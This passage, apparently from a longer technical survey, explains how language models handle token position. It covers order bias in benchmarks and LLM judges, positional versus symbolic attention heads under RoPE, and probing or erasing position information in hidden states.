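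Editing the position indices in the Tim sentence creates an even stranger input. In "Tim saw a key and a box", an experimenter could give "a key" the indices 5 and 6 and "a box" the indices 2 and 3. Counting back from "it", the key is now four positions away and the box seven, although the words haven't moved. But "box" still attends to "key", which now has a higher index than "box". In normal training, a token in a decoder never attends to one with a higher index than its own.

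*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PINE, a method that reassigns indices in a way that avoids this. PINE is for inputs whose order should not matter, such as a set of documents or two answers to compare. It lets the documents attend to each other in both directions. When a document's tokens are the queries, PINE places that document last and orders the others by relevance, with the most relevant nearest. It calculates relevance without using positions. Since no step depends on the original order, the output can't depend on it either. The proof needs both the two-way attention and the new indices, because new indices alone would leave the causal mask in place.

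Wang and colleagues tested PINE on models that had to choose the better of two answers. Without PINE, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters was right 87.2% of the time when the better answer came first and 75.7% when it came second. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 29.5% and 76.6%. If a model ignored content, its two scores would add up to 100%. The small model's add up to 106%, so it hardly used content. With PINE, the large model scored 82.9%, compared with 81.1% without it when the answers were in random order.

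A simpler method gives all documents the same indices and blocks attention between them. This also makes the output independent of order, but Llama 3 8B then scored 61.7%, below the 64.8% it reached without modification. Editing the indices can remove the order effect but also damage a model's ability to compare answers, so the change in accuracy doesn't measure how much the original model relied on position.

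### Order effects in newer models

The best-known order effect comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), in which Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a stack of documents, one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when that document was in the middle of the stack.

Position affects newer models much less. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, used 20 documents per question and put the relevant one in five different places. On English questions, the gap between the best and worst place was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model they tested. The 2023 study used different questions, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Most models still did slightly better when the relevant document was at either end.

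In a second experiment, Li and colleagues took about 14,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and put the correct option at A in every question, then at B, then C, then D. The table shows the percentage-point gap in accuracy between the best and worst letter.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
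| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Larger models were generally steadier, but GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points on Chinese questions, even when it reasoned step by step. The prompt matters too, as the 56.9 points for the smallest model show. Li and colleagues suggest that examples can introduce a bias of their own if certain letters are correct more often than others.

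Models that judge other models' answers vary widely in how much the order of the answers affects them. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) showed 21 judges pairs of answers in both orders and measured how far the win share of the answer shown first was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. They had predicted less than 0.05 for three judges designed for extended reasoning, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro met the prediction, at 0.038.

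The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a modest 0.041 in that study. *BayesJudge* (2026) had the same model compare summaries. The model's verdict depended on their order in 908 cases, and in 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second.

### Averages and individual answers

The same averages can occur with different numbers of order-dependent answers. Suppose the invented model's 80% and 60% come from 100 pairs of nouns. It might have picked the tool in both orders for 60 pairs, the container in both orders for 20, and the last noun in both orders for the remaining 20. It might instead have picked the tool in both orders for 40 pairs, the last noun in both orders for 40, and the first noun in both orders for 20. Reordering changes 20 answers in the first case and 60 in the second.

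*More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026) compared models' answers under two random orders of the options. On tasks with graded scales, the models chose the same option in both orders for only 58% to 78% of items, although average accuracy differed by less than one point between the orders.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, express the relationship exactly. They ask each question once for every rotation of its options. A question whose answer never changes then contributes one answer to each place, so any unevenness must come from the others:

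unevenness over all questions = flip rate × unevenness among questions that flip.

The flip rate is the share of questions for which the chosen option changes with the order, and unevenness is the standard deviation of the share of answers each position receives. Many flips in all directions can produce the same unevenness as a few flips towards one position. The judges' scores in Norman and colleagues' study have the same limitation, since a judge that often changes its verdict but favours neither position would score close to zero.

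Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that the flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Flips were also concentrated on questions where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities, even among questions it got wrong in every order. Order sensitivity therefore partly measures uncertainty about content, though the correlations don't prove that uncertainty causes the flips.

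Some flips may be unrelated to position. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options of a law school admission test changed 25% to 30% of small models' results, but about as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The paper attributes this to randomness. Preferences for different positions on different questions could produce the same balance, so the experimenter also needs to repeat the test without shuffling. Norman and colleagues repeated their test with the order unchanged, and Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the strongest bias, was among the most consistent.

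### From order effects to mechanisms

If swapping the nouns changes the output, order matters somehow, but this doesn't show that the model, or any component of it, follows a rule such as "take the last noun". The swap may have made the phrase less natural or changed what the second noun's vector contains, and either could affect heads that respond only to content. When two answers are nearly tied, even a slight effect of this kind can change the choice. These explanations are much weaker if the model chooses the noun in the same position across many noun pairs, sentence frames and nonsense words. Even then, the experimenter needs the filler and the third noun to tell whether the rule depends on distance or rank.

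A stable output also doesn't show that positional mechanisms are absent. If the preference for the key is strong enough, as in the example with scores of 5 and 1, position still contributes to the score but almost never changes the answer. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study by Tamba of four commercial models in which position bias was detectable only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models made too few errors for the bias to show.

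Li and colleagues found that extended reasoning made DeepSeek-V3.2 much less sensitive to the order of its input, and suggest that reasoning separates the answer from positional bias. But in two thirds of the 65 questions they examined where reasoning had helped, the model had become better at comparing conflicting documents or finding the relevant one. Its answers may therefore have become more stable because it used the content better, while its positional bias remained as strong as before.

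PINE is designed to give the same output whatever order the documents come in, but the model still uses position throughout, because PINE places the most relevant documents nearest to the query. A positional mechanism can also give the right answer in every order. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found one by exchanging internal states between paired inputs. It looks up an answer by the rank of its clause. If "Pete loves jam" and "Ann loves pie" trade places, the mechanism finds who loves pie by looking up the first clause instead of the second, and the answer is still Ann.

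## Can attention heads be sorted into positional and symbolic ones?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' clause mechanism uses position even though its answers stay the same after reordering, so a model's answers alone can't show how it produces them. Researchers with access to a model's internals can apply the reordering test to a single attention head by moving the earlier tokens and checking whether the head still attends to the same positions or follows the tokens to their new ones. Urrutia and colleagues formalized this idea with two definitions, a theorem and a pair of scores, and published the final version as *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention in Transformers* (2026).

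### Two definitions and a theorem

For one querying token and the tokens before it, let a(k, j) be the logit that token k's vector would get at position j. The head's actual logits are a(1, 1), a(2, 2) and so on, since each token is at its own position. The other values are hypothetical, but anyone who knows the head's formula can calculate them by combining one token's vector with another token's index.

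For a fixed query, a head acts positionally on a text if a(k, j) depends only on the position j, and symbolically if it depends only on the vector k.

Suppose the tokens "coin", "key" and "box" precede the query "it". The table gives all the logits of two invented heads.

| | Positional head: place 1 | place 2 | place 3 | Symbolic head: place 1 | place 2 | place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
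| key | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| box | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the original order, both heads have the logits 0, 1 and 2, so both give 9% of their attention to the coin, 24% to the key and 67% to the box. If the vectors for "key" and "box" trade places, the positional head still gives 67% to place 3, which now holds the key, while the symbolic head still gives 67% to the box, which is now at place 2.

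A head that met both definitions would have the same number in every cell of its table. It would give each of the three tokens a third of its attention. Urrutia and colleagues call this the exclusion principle, and their theorem extends it to heads that meet the definitions only approximately:

variance of the actual logits ≤ P + S.

P is the average squared change in a logit when another token's vector replaces the one at a position, and it is 0 for a positional head. S is the average squared change when a vector moves to another position, and it is 0 for a symbolic head.

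The proof compares two actual logits, the key's a(2, 2) and the box's a(3, 3), using a hypothetical one, a(3, 2), which is the logit with the box's vector in the key's place. Going from a(2, 2) to a(3, 2) changes only the vector, and going from a(3, 2) to a(3, 3) changes only the place. If both kinds of change are small on average, the actual logits must be close together on average too. For the positional head in the table, the variance is 2/3, P is 0 and S is 4/3. If P and S were both 0.01, no token could get more than about 1.4 times the weight of another.

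The theorem is much weaker for long texts. Suppose a head gives one token out of 1,000 a logit of 10, wherever it appears, and gives all the others 0. That token gets 96% of the attention, but the variance of the logits is only 0.1 and P is only 0.2. By these averages, this sharply focused symbolic head is also nearly positional.

The theorem also doesn't sort all heads into two groups, because a head can fit neither definition. This should be common with RoPE, since content shifts the distance at which each plane responds most strongly.

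### From definitions to scores

A text has far too many permutations to test, so Urrutia and colleagues divide it into blocks and swap two blocks at a time. Let v be the pair of average attention weights at the two places before the swap, and v′ the pair at the same places afterwards. Then

positional score = average of cos(v′, v),

symbolic score = average of cos(v′, v reversed),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Swaps between blocks with very different weights count for more in the average. This reduces the problem with long texts, because it emphasises the few blocks that receive most of the attention.

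For example, suppose a head gives two blocks average weights of 0.6 and 0.2.

| Weights at the same places after the swap | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.06 and 0.02 | 1 | 0.6 |

The first two rows show that a perfectly positional head can have a symbolic score well above zero, and vice versa. The head in the third row is halfway between the two types and scores 0.89 on both, although it originally attended three times as much to one block as to the other. Two high scores therefore imply uniform attention only if both are close to 1.

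The last row is more troubling because the positional score is still 1 even though 90% of the attention to these blocks has moved elsewhere after the swap. This happens because the cosine depends only on the ratio of the two weights. If a head gives most of its attention to the first token of a text, as many do, the scores would classify it by the little attention it gives to everything else.

### The profile of a real model

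Urrutia and colleagues computed the scores for all 208 heads of Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. Their prompt listed 256 people and their favourite colours, in sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", and then asked for one person's colour. Each name-colour pair formed a block, and the swaps involved nine evenly spaced blocks. They adapted the task from *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). The task suits this test because a model could find the colour by either the person's name or the pair's position in the list.

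Heads in early layers tended to have high positional scores, while those in later layers were more symbolic. Positional and symbolic scores were negatively correlated across the model. Urrutia and colleagues ran the same analysis on two Llama 3.2 models and two Qwen2 models.

Symbolic behaviour predominated when the question was about the first pair, but positional behaviour gradually became predominant as the question moved towards the last pair. The model's parameters were the same in every case, so a head's scores describe its behaviour on a particular prompt, not a fixed property of the head.

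The definitions apply to a head "on an input", so a head's classification can change from one input to another. If a text repeats one word many times and the key vectors are identical, every RoPE head acts positionally on it, because the logits have no differences in content to reflect. Calling a head positional without qualification would require similar scores across many prompts and questions.

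### Fast and slow rotations

Since a RoPE logit is a sum over planes, Urrutia and colleagues also scored each plane as if it were a separate head. Slow planes tended to behave symbolically, and moderately fast planes positionally. In some heads, the fastest planes scored high on both measures, which suggests nearly uniform attention.

The idea that speed matters in this way comes from *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, in which Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues examined Gemma 7B. They measured the average length of the query and key vectors in each plane, which limits how much that plane can add to a logit. In every layer, these lengths were greatest in the slow planes. A few heads relied mainly on the fastest planes, and these heads attended by position. One head in the first layer attended from each token to itself, and another attended from each token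 to the one before it.

Fast-rotating planes suit positional heads because moving a token by one position noticeably changes the planes' contribution to the attention score. Barbero and colleagues proved that a RoPE head can concentrate its attention on the previous token as sharply as desired, and that a NoPE head can't. If the same token appears twice in a text with identical vectors, a NoPE head has to give both occurrences the same weight.

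They suspected that the slow planes carry semantic information, because distance barely affects them. The evidence for this is weaker. Their example of a semantic head attends to apostrophes, which requires token identity but not the meaning of any word. The head also depends on position, because only the token directly after an apostrophe attends to it. All other tokens attend to the marker at the start of the text.

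To test their theory, Barbero and colleagues trained models with two billion parameters and removed the rotation from the slowest quarter of the planes. Perplexity fell from 4.46 to 4.44 on one dataset and stayed at 6.44 on another. These models evidently didn't need the slow rotations, but such small differences are weak evidence about what information the planes carried.

Barbero and colleagues found that the fastest planes are positional, while Urrutia and colleagues found that they are often uniform. The block averages may explain some of the difference. The fastest plane rotates by one radian per token, completing a turn in 6.3 tokens. A block such as "Alice likes the color Red" with its line break is about six tokens long, so averaging over it would cancel most of what this plane contributes. When Urrutia and colleagues swapped single tokens in short sequences in a follow-up study,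 the positional heads did use the fastest planes. The follow-up also used different models and tasks, so it doesn't prove that averaging explains the difference.

Other work supports a link between fast rotation and positional attention, at least for heads that attend to the previous token. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between attending to the previous token and using high frequencies in a Llama model. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) adds that positional behaviour should depend on which positional patterns are useful in the training data. A plane's rotation speed is therefore a clue to its function in a given model, but researchers still have to check what it does.

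### Tasks that call for one kind of head

Urrutia and colleagues designed two tasks to isolate positional and symbolic attention. In the index task, the model receives a row of symbols followed by a number and has to output the symbol at that absolute index. In the retrieval task, it receives symbols paired with numbers, followed by one of the symbols, and has to find the matching pair.

A one-layer model with a single symbolic head can't solve the index task. If two symbols trade places, each keeps its attention weight, so the head's output stays the same even when the correct answer changes. A positional head fails at retrieval because, when two pairs trade places, each gets the other's attention weight, although the correct answer hasn't changed. The proof for the positional head assumes that nothing processes the head's output before the model answers.

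A single RoPE plane is enough for the index task. All key vectors are the same, and the number in the query sets the angle that aligns the query with the key at the requested position. The logit at any other position is cos(nθ), where n is its distance from the requested position and θ is the rotation per token. If θ is too large, the cosine repeats and several positions match. If θ is too small, neighbouring positions are hard to tell apart. With a rotation of half a turn over 33 tokens, the correct position gets a logit of 1 and its neighbours get 0.995.

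To see whether training finds such solutions, Urrutia and colleagues trained models with one layer, one head and one plane on sequences of 33 tokens. They used ten values of θ, from no rotation to one full turn over the sequence. Models with small angles did poorly on the index task, and those with large angles did poorly on retrieval. With unsuitable angles, accuracy depended on where the answer was in the sequence. Accuracy was lowest in the middle for the index task, much like the pattern in *Lost in the Middle*, and highest in the middle for retrieval.

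A third task, partial induction, requires both abilities. The queried symbol occurs at least twice, and the model has to return the pair from its last occurrence. One plane wasn't enough, but a model with two could solve the task if one plane didn't rotate and the other rotated slowly. The fixed plane identifies the matching symbols, and the rotating one gives a slightly higher logit to the nearer match.

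The rotation speed thus controlled how well the models could do each task. But each setting required training a new model, so the experiment shows what a head can learn with a given plane and doesn't establish that slow planes in Gemma cause its answers. Even the largest angle, 0.19 radians per token, was only about a fifth of the fastest rotation in standard RoPE.

### Counting back and matching letters

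For the follow-up, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia and colleagues devised two multi-step tasks. In the number task, each number gives the distance to the next relevant token. In "m c t 2 1 2", the last number leads two places back to another 2, which leads two places back to the answer, c. In the letter task, the second letter of a pair leads to the pair that begins with that letter. In "c5 d7 gd ab fg", fg leads to gd, which leads to d7.

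They trained a 12-layer model with one head per layer on each task, using sequences of 17 tokens that required one to four steps. Before training, all heads scored high on both measures because their attention was nearly uniform. Accuracy reached its maximum only after the heads had become pure, scoring high on one measure and low on the other.

The model for the letter task used only symbolic heads. The model for the number task used positional heads to count back and symbolic heads to carry the result through the remaining layers. Its positional heads appeared one after another during training, and it learned to take one step, then two, then three and four. The letter model learned all four almost at once.

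Urrutia and colleagues' analysis shows that counting back in the number task requires a positional head in a one-layer model, but that either kind of head could carry the result forward. The trained model used symbolic heads for this second step, but that was observed in only one training run. It doesn't establish their conclusion that the task requires both kinds of head.

The definition classes the counting heads as positional because their logits don't depend on the content of the keys. But the content of the querying token determines how far back a head attends, two places for a 2 and five places for a 5.

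### Robustness to longer texts

The follow-up also includes a theorem about length. It concerns the gap between the highest and second-highest logit, since a head with no gap can't single out the right token. For simple one-plane heads that Urrutia and colleagues constructed, the gap at length n is at most

- the smaller of 1 − cos θ and 2π²/n² for counting back;
- 1 − cos(ω − nθ) for matching letters, where ω is a full turn divided by the number of letters.

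As the length grows from 16 to 100, the bound falls from 0.077 to 0.002 for counting and from 0.26 to 0.13 for matching. These values assume an alphabet of eight letters and use angles taken from the trained models, θ = 0.8 for counting and 0.0027 for matching.

Counting is harder with a fast plane because the plane keeps returning to almost the same angle. With θ = 0.8, the correct token has a logit of 1, a token eight places from it has 0.993, and a token 55 places from it has 0.9998. As the text gets longer, the best false match gets closer to the correct token's logit. Matching can use a slow plane, in which the angle between neighbouring letters is much larger than the rotation caused by moderate distances. Without any rotation, the bound for matching doesn't shrink at all.

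To test this, Urrutia and colleagues lengthened the sequences by adding tokens before the part that contained the answer. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to a length of 850, or 53 times the original. The number model hardly generalised. Tokens added there don't increase the distance between the answer and the query, so the test measures resistance to distractors. Retrieval over long distances might be harder.

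The theorem correctly predicted which model would do better, but not how long an input it could handle. With the values above, the bound for matching reaches zero at about 290 tokens, long before 850. A trained model has many planes, and these may preserve a gap that a single plane would lose. The bounds are also upper limits, so even a high bound doesn't guarantee a usable gap.

The commercial models described earlier took one-step versions of the tasks. Their accuracy at the shortest and longest lengths complicates the comparison.

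| Length | Task | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Number | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 12 | Letter | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 300 | Number | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 300 | Letter | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Only GPT-5.4 could count back reliably in short sequences and then lost the ability as they grew. The other two models already had trouble at length 12, which a theory based on sequence length doesn't explain. Both GPT models also lost much of their accuracy on letters.

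The selection of models also favoured the letter task. Urrutia and colleagues excluded any model that scored below 85% on that task at length 16, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, but set no minimum for the number task. They also excluded Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which wrote out their reasoning instead of giving a single token. The gap at short lengths is therefore partly a result of the selection. GPT-5.4's steep decline on numbers is better evidence for the theory.

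### One head, two labels

The definitions involve permuting fixed vectors. In the Gemma experiment, however, Urrutia and colleagues swapped name-colour pairs in the prompt, according to the appendix, so the model computed all its vectors again. The two procedures are equivalent in the first layer of a RoPE model, because a token's vector doesn't yet depend on its position. In later layers, they can lead to opposite labels for the same head.

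Vectors can contain information about order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identified a part of the activations that mainly encodes whether an item comes first, second, or later in the input, and found that it affects which attribute a model links to which entity.

Suppose a model reads "Tim saw a key and a box. The second thing he saw was the", and its early layers add a "first" tag to the vector of "key" and a "second" tag to the vector of "box". A late head then compares these tags with a "second" tag in the query. It gives a logit of 4 to a matching tag and 0 to any other, at any distance. If we ignore the remaining tokens, "box" gets 98% of the attention.

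| Procedure | Earlier place | Later place | Attention to later place | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | key, tag "first" | box, tag "second" | 98% | | |
| Swap the stored vectors | box, tag "second" | key, tag "first" | 2% | 0.04 | 1 |
| Swap the words and run the model again | box, tag "first" | key, tag "second" | 98% | 1 | 0.04 |

If an experimenter swaps the stored vectors, the tag moves with the box and the attention follows, so the head is symbolic by the formal definition. If the experimenter swaps the words instead, the early layers reassign the tags, and the key is now second. The attention stays at the later place, so the head appears positional.

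Both results are correct. Swapping vectors tests what the head does with its inputs, and this head matches tags regardless of distance. Swapping words tests the head together with all the layers before it, and together they select by ordinal rank. An experimenter who used only the second test might conclude that this head tracks order, when the early layers do.

Questions that mention a name, like those for Gemma, add another complication. If the swap moves the person named in the question, the tag in the query changes too, and attention follows that person to the new place. The same kind of head then looks symbolic even when the experimenter swaps the words. If the swap involves two other people, the query's tag stays the same, and any attention that spills over to neighbouring ranks stays with those ranks, so the head looks positional.

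The opposite mismatch is also possible. An early layer might compute from the words that the key is seven tokens back and write this distance into the vector of "it". A later head that attends seven tokens back is positional by the formal definition, but swapping the words changes the distance in the query, so the attention follows the key.

Research on other tasks suggests that such cases occur in practice. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes earlier work on heads that attend to the correct answer letter in multiple-choice questions and select it by its place in the order of the letters. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) found that, in models that process both images and text, an internal ordering of the objects seemed to influence where some "semantic matching heads" attend.

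An experimenter could run both procedures and compare the labels. If the labels differ, information about order is probably reaching the head through its vectors. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* presents a toolkit that comes close to the fixed-vector test, storing query and key vectors from a normal run and recalculating the logits for other distances. Its "Semantic Score" is higher when changes in distance rarely alter which of two keys has the larger logit. The tag-matching head would get a perfect Semantic Score, although its tags contain only ordinal rank.

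### From attention to answers

Even a correct label describes only where a head attends. What the head passes on depends on its value vectors. The counting head that Urrutia and colleagues constructed attends purely by distance, but its output also depends on content. Its value vectors are zero for numbers, so it copies only letters. The label also doesn't show whether the model needs the head. Testing that requires an ablation, such as the single-head removals described earlier.

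Later processing can reverse a head's apparent role. Urrutia and colleagues give an example, which they call rather artificial, of a positional head in a model that solves a small retrieval task. Given the pairs a1 and b2, followed by the query b, the model correctly answers b2 even though the head attends mostly to a1. Whatever the pairs are, the head gives 67% of its attention to the first, 9% to the second and the rest to the query.

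The head's output still records all three tokens, because each has its own coordinate and a weight of 9% is enough to show that b2 is present. A feed-forward layer then finds the pair with the same letter as the query and returns b2. If the pairs swap places, b2 gets 67% of the attention and a1 gets 9%, as the definition of a positional head requires, and the model still answers b2.

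## Can position be read out of hidden states, or deleted from them?

In that example, the answer depended on what the head passed on, regardless of what it attended to most. Researchers therefore also study hidden states, the vectors that carry information from layer to layer. Some try to split these vectors into positional and content parts. Others train a probe to read position from them, or delete the position signal and see what the model can no longer do.

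### Splitting hidden states by averaging

Suppose an experimenter runs a model on thousands of texts and averages the hidden states at index 6. The words there differ from text to text, so their influence should mostly cancel and leave what all tokens at index 6 have in common. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, turned this idea into a decomposition. They write the state of text c at index t in a given layer as

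h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + rest(c, t).

Here μ is the average of all the states. The position part, pos(t), is the average state at index t over all texts, minus μ. The context part, ctx(c), is the average state over all tokens of text c, minus μ. The last term, rest(c, t), is the state at index t of text c minus the other three terms.

They applied the method to four models, with these results on a collection of web pages:

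| Model | Position encoding | Dimensions of hidden state | Estimated dimensions of position part | Relative size of position part | Cosine between position and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | position vectors | 768 | 11 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | position vectors | 768 | 13 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 1,024 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | RoPE | 4,096 | 9 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The position part is low-dimensional in all four models. Song and Zhong also describe it as nearly orthogonal (perpendicular) to the context part, but this is clear only for the two models with position vectors. They give a cosine of about 0.1 for random vectors, and the cosine between the two parts is higher than that in both BLOOM and Llama 2, reaching 0.32 for Llama 2 on Wikipedia text. These values are averages over layers, and the layers of BLOOM and Llama 2 differ widely.

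The context part is also a poor proxy for content. It is an average over a whole text, so "key" and "box" in the Tim sentence share it. Song and Zhong found that it clusters by document and topic. The difference between "key" and "box" must be in the remainder, which they say contains token-specific information and isn't negligible. Their GPT-2 result therefore shows that a token's index is nearly orthogonal to the topic of its text, but leaves open how position relates to a word's identity or meaning.

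When they analyse attention, Song and Zhong combine the context part and the remainder into a single content vector. This vector contains everything except the average effect of position, so it also includes any interaction between position and context. Combining the parts lets them estimate the four terms of the attention logit in deeper layers, where they can't be read from a lookup table. In GPT-2, the position-position term dominated in a head that attends to neighbouring tokens, and the content-content term dominated in heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token or to the token after that copy.

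*Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) uses the same kind of average to split each query, key, value and layer output into a positional vector and a "semantic" vector. The label "semantic" needs the same caution here.

### What the averages leave out

The position part depends on the sample of texts. If every text began with "Tim saw a key", the average hidden state at index 3 would include information about the word "key". Real samples are less extreme, but the relative size of Llama 2's position part still ranged from 0.07 on Wikipedia text to 0.21 on program code.

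*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) avoids this problem by averaging over sequences of random tokens, in which no word is more likely at one position than at another. Wang used it on Pythia, a family of models with RoPE, and found a usable position signal in their hidden states. However, the models may process random tokens differently from ordinary text.

An average can also miss a signal completely, even with a perfectly balanced sample. Suppose one coordinate of a noun's hidden state takes these values:

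| | First place | Last place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Box | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coordinate is +1 if the key comes before the box and −1 if the box comes first. Its average is 0 for each position and for each noun, so the whole signal is in what remains after subtracting those averages.

The model can still use it. Let a be this coordinate, and let b be another coordinate that is +1 for the key and −1 for the box. The product ab is +1 for a noun in first place and −1 for a noun in last place. A feed-forward layer can compute this product with two units, as max(0, a + b) + max(0, −a − b) − 1.

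The directions of a and b are perpendicular, yet the next layer multiplies the two signals, so orthogonality doesn't guarantee separate processing. Song and Zhong prove that a head's attention splits into separate factors for position and content if the two parts are nearly orthogonal and, as a further condition, the head's weights are built from a few directions of each. They saw roughly this structure in many GPT-2 heads, but the theorem doesn't cover feed-forward layers.

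Two features can be statistically dependent even if a model stores them in orthogonal directions. For example, if tools usually come first, a signal for "tool" helps predict a noun's position. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) presents a theory that predicts orthogonal subspaces for factors that are conditionally independent in the process that generates the data. Word order and meaning often go together in language, so the theory gives no general reason to expect their representations to be orthogonal.

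### Reading position with a probe

A probe can test for position even if a hidden state doesn't split into separate parts. Lequeu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a token's absolute index in 512-token documents from the hidden states of small encoders. They report R², the share of the variation in the index that the probe predicts. Always guessing the average index would score 0. With added position vectors, R² was 0.99 in the first layer but 0.24 or 0.34 in the last (the paper gives both figures). With RoPE, it never exceeded 0.32.

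Even with an R² of 0.99, the probe's typical error is about 15 tokens, because indices spread evenly over 512 positions have a standard deviation of 148. The probe can therefore tell the beginning of a document from the end, but it can't reliably distinguish the positions of nearby words such as "key" and "box".

For the RoPE encoder, the probe did much better when predicting how far through its sentence a token was, with R² reaching 0.73. A probe can partly infer this from the words, since a full stop ends a sentence and a subject tends to come early. In Lequeu and colleagues' model with separate streams, the semantic stream alone was enough for this prediction. A successful position probe may therefore be using content that correlates with position.

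Several controls help rule out the possibility that a probe is recognizing particular words instead of their position. The most direct is to train the probe on some words and test it on others. If it learned to identify the first noun in texts about keys and boxes, it should also be able to do so in texts about wrenches and jars.

Another control checks whether the probe is powerful enough to memorise words. Experimenters assign each word a fixed random rank and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe learns the random ranks as well as the real ones, its success with the real ranks may come from memorising which words tend to come first.

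Probing an untrained copy of the model shows how much positional information comes from the architecture alone. If the model uses added position vectors, the first layer should contain a lot of it. Even without those vectors, the causal mask gives the hidden states some positional information before training.

The type of probe also matters. In the four-state example, a linear probe trained on a and b in the usual way predicts the place no better than guessing, while a small neural network can recover it perfectly. But a neural network can compute something the model never computes, so its success is weaker evidence about what the model computes.

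Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, used several safeguards when probing for ordinal rank. Each prompt assigned 20 objects to boxes and included a question about which box contained a given object. They trained a linear probe on 1,000 prompts to predict each box label's rank in the list from the hidden state at that label, then tested it on 1,000 other prompts. Guessing would give 5% accuracy. They used a second probe to predict which object was in the box, to check whether any loss of information was specific to rank.

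They compared three decoders with 665 million parameters and the same training settings. The first used RoPE and unrestricted attention in every layer. The second also used RoPE throughout, but half of its layers could attend only to the nearest 128 tokens. The third was like the second but had no positional encoding in its unrestricted layers.

| Model | Rank probe | Object probe | Answers that follow rank |
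|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, all layers unrestricted | 94.8% | 99.0% | 17.6% |
| RoPE, half the layers local | 91.6% | 98.8% | 19.4% |
| RoPE in the local layers only | 82.7% | 99.4% | 10.0% |

The last column comes from a separate test, in which Enouen and Galhotra transplanted hidden states from one prompt into another and recorded which box the model then named. In the first model, the probe could read the rank almost perfectly, but fewer than a fifth of the answers followed it. In the second model, the rank was slightly harder to read, but slightly more of the answers followed it.

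Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the third model relies less on rank because its hidden states represent rank less well. The stable object probe supports their reading that the loss is specific to rank. But there are only three models, and the second runs slightly against this pattern, so the link between how readable rank is and how much a model uses it remains a hypothesis.

### Deleting what a probe can read

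Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by deleting it from the hidden states. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes the main linear methods of deletion. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains a linear probe, removes the direction the probe relies on, and repeats this until linear probes fail. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) explains that RLACE, which followed INLP, trains a linear predictor against an edit designed to make it fail.

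LEACE, introduced in 2023, replaces this search with a formula. If z is the property to erase and h′ the edited hidden state, LEACE ensures that

Cov(h′, z) = 0

and, among the edits of its kind that achieve this, changes the hidden states as little as possible. A linear probe trained on the edited states then does no better than one that ignores them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this holds for the data used to fit the eraser but not automatically for new data, and that nonlinear probes may still recover the property.

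A further difficulty with using LEACE to erase position is that it also alters semantic features that correlate with position. Suppose each text mentions one tool and one container, and the tool comes first in 80% of texts. A noun's hidden state has one coordinate for place (+1 for first, −1 for last) and one for type (+1 for a tool, −1 for a container). Because type correlates with place at 0.6, LEACE sets the place coordinate to zero and also subtracts 0.6 times its old value from the type coordinate.

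| Noun | Share of nouns | Type coordinate before | Type coordinate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, first | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Tool, last | 10% | 1 | 1.6 |
| Container, first | 10% | −1 | −1.6 |
| Container, last | 40% | −1 | −0.4 |

The edited coordinate averages 0 for both first and last nouns, so the linear guarantee holds. But in the usual order, the gap between the tool and the container has shrunk from 2 to 0.8. If the model now picks the key less often, this weaker signal for meaning could be the cause.

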